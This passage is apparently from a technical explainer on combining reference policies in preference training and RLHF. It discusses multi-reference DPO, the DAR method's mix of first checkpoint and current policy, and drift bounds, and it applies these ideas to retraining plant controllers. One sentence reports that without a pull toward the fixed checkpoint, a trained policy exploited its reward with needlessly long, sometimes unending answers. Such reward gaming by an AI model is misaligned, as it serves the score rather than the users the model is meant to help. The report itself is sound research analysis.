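References with equal weights can also have unequal influence. If the operator who prefers 60 is erratic, with a standard deviation of 5, the geometric mean centres on 42.8 because the more consistent operator has more influence. An estimated reference with a falsely small spread would dominate in the same way. Two conventional controllers that each compute one exact setting have no geometric mean when they disagree, so every policy would get an infinite penalty.

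### Several references in preference training

The geometric mean is easy to use in DPO, because its margin between the preferred and rejected responses is the weighted average of the references' margins. For example, with equal weights, margins of −3 and 1 give −1. The constant C cancels. The references can have different token vocabularies, because each is used only to score whole responses.

The best-known method, from Le, Tran and colleagues' *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), instead optimizes a lower bound on the multi-reference objective. This replaces the geometric mean with a weighted harmonic mean, which is even closer to the smallest probability. In the calculator example, the resulting reference policy would call the tool 0.0003% of the time. For the valve, it also peaks at 50, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6. Le and colleagues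 report better results than DPO with one reference, on preference data and on tests of mathematics and truthfulness.

A later test was much less favourable. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from five model families. They compared the harmonic-mean method with a simpler one that averages a separate DPO loss for each reference, and tried several ways of setting the weights. The original method gives more weight to references that separate the two responses in a pair by a wide margin, whichever response they favour. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this invites overfitting, because the method computes the weights from the same pair it then trains on.

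The alternative weights beat the original ones on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety. But for six of the seven references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone beat every method that used all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method beat single-reference DPO, and the margin may be noise. Several others, including the original, failed within a few batches because their gradients became undefined, perhaps due to the longer responses.

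Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mostly keeps the text coherent, and that the choice of reference matters little. This fits poorly with the gains Pan and colleagues reported from stronger references, but Pan's team measured win rates, while Wu and Echarghaoui trained on 5,000 pairs for one pass and measured how often the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly. Every combination they tested also included all seven references, so one unsuitable model could have worsened every result, and they did not test the exact geometric mean. Their results are still a good reason to try the best single reference before combining several.

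### The first checkpoint and the current policy

A more promising pair is a fixed reference and a recent copy of the policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conflict between PPO's clipping, which limits each update, and the penalty for distance from the supervised checkpoint. An update has to satisfy both, and the region where it can shrinks as the current policy moves away from the checkpoint. Training then can't reach good policies outside that region, even when a small, stable step would lead to them.

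Their objective replaces the separate restraints with one weighted penalty:

expected advantage − β · [ α · KL(π ‖ first) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ current) ].

The advantage is a response's reward minus the current policy's average reward on the same prompt. By the derivation above, the effective reference is the geometric mean of the first checkpoint and the current policy, so it changes during training but always depends partly on the first checkpoint.

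The most direct test adds this penalty to PPO. On a dialogue task, a judge model preferred ordinary PPO's answers over the supervised checkpoint's answers 80.9% of the time. This rose to 88.4% when the two-reference penalty replaced clipping, and to 90.4% when both were used. Restoring clipping did no harm, which suggests that it was not the main obstacle. The gain may have come mostly from a weaker pull toward the checkpoint.

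He and colleagues then turn the objective into a simpler method, DAR. It samples responses from the current policy and trains on them as if they were example answers, each with the weight

( first(a) / current(a) )^α · exp( advantage / β ).

With α = 0.1, a response's weight is halved when the response becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the first checkpoint. The table gives win rates against the supervised checkpoint. Qwen 2.5 had a newer judge as well as a newer base model, so its scores are not comparable with Qwen 2's.

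| Task | Qwen 2 7B, best of PPO, RLOO and GRPO | Qwen 2 7B, DAR | Qwen 2.5 7B, best of PPO, RLOO and GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 83.0% | 98.3% | 68.8% | 80.1% |
| Helpful dialogue | 88.0% | 93.2% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 85.5% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for harmless dialogue. DAR changes both the reference and the training loss, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributes. With the same two references but a standard reinforcement learning update, the reward collapsed during training, so the new loss is responsible for some of DAR's stability.

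They also varied α on the dialogue task. Lowering it improved performance and made answers longer. But at α = 0, with no pull toward the first checkpoint, the policy exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never ended. Even a small weight on the fixed reference therefore made a difference.

However, DAR's cap on the weights limits the effect of the fixed reference, the first checkpoint, mainly to responses that are close to average. The method rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and caps each weight at 20, the value that worked best in the tests. At β = 0.05, which the researchers used when varying α, a response that is as likely as it was under the first checkpoint reaches the cap once its advantage exceeds 0.15. If its advantage is 1, the first checkpoint has no effect on its weight until its log-probability has risen by about 170 nats.

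### How far the policy can drift from the fixed reference

Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum, the reward never changes, and the policy from the last round becomes the moving reference. Subtracting an average from every reward doesn't affect the optimum, so rewards can stand in for advantages. If the policy after t rounds is first(a) · exp( c · r(a)/β ), rescaled, then the next round replaces c with

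(1 − α) · c + 1.

Starting from zero, c rises toward 1/α and stops there. The policy therefore settles at

first(a) · exp( r(a) / (αβ) ) / Z.

With resets alone, c rises by 1 every round without limit. A fixed second reference limits cumulative drift, but only as much as a single fixed reference with penalty strength αβ would. In the three-response example with β = 1 and equal weights, the policy stops where it would be after two resets, with response C at 14%. With α = 0.1, response C ends at 99.8%.

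Much depends on α for the vessel from the last section. The crew runs it at an average of 92 degrees, the safe limit is 100, and each round of resets adds 0.8 degrees.

| Weight on the crew (α) | Average after 5 rounds | Final average | Final divergence from the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 100 | 8 nats |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 96 | 2 nats |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 0.3 nats |
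| 1 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 0.1 nats |

At α = 0.1, the drift stops only when the average temperature reaches the safe limit. The stopping point also depends on the reward, so if an extra degree earned twice as much, every final average would be twice as far from 92. An engineer who needs a firm limit should cap the divergence from the crew instead of only penalizing it. With the spread unchanged, a cap of 0.5 nats keeps the average at or below 94 degrees, however large the reward for extra heat.

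A single fixed reference with a smaller penalty would lead to the same final policy, so the moving reference can help only by changing how training gets there. It keeps each step small, which matters when the reward model or the estimated values are reliable only near the current policy. DAR's charts of reward against divergence don't establish how much this helps, because they plot DAR's divergence as the weighted sum from its objective. At α = 0.1, a policy 50 nats from the first checkpoint but close to the current one would be plotted at only about 5 nats.

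### A possible version for plants

The same pairing could suit a plant that retrains its controller regularly. What follows is a proposal, not a description of a tested system:

1. Keep the prior controller as the fixed reference, and give it an artificial spread around each setting it computes.
2. Use the controller now in service as the moving reference.
3. Train the next controller with a penalty toward each, and a cap on its divergence from the prior controller.
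4. Install it after a review. It then becomes the moving reference, while the prior controller stays fixed.

Hu and colleagues' offline method has a similar structure, but they tested it only in simulation. DAR needs fresh samples from the current policy, so engineers who have only logs would need a simulator or a different training method.

Besides limiting drift, the fixed reference would help the controller adapt when the plant changes. In the earlier retraining example, five rounds of resets moved the valve to 68. After a repair returned the best position to 60, one more round brought the valve back only to 66.9. With the original reference kept at equal weight, five rounds move the valve to 66.1, and the round after the repair moves it to 63.0. Each later round halves what remains of the outdated evidence.

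The pairing also has the geometric mean's weakness, since it can centre on a setting that neither controller uses. If the prior controller holds a valve at 40 and the one in service holds it at 60, the combined reference centres on 50, so engineers should check that the plant can run safely between the two. They would also have to review the fixed reference, and perhaps replace it, after any change of equipment.
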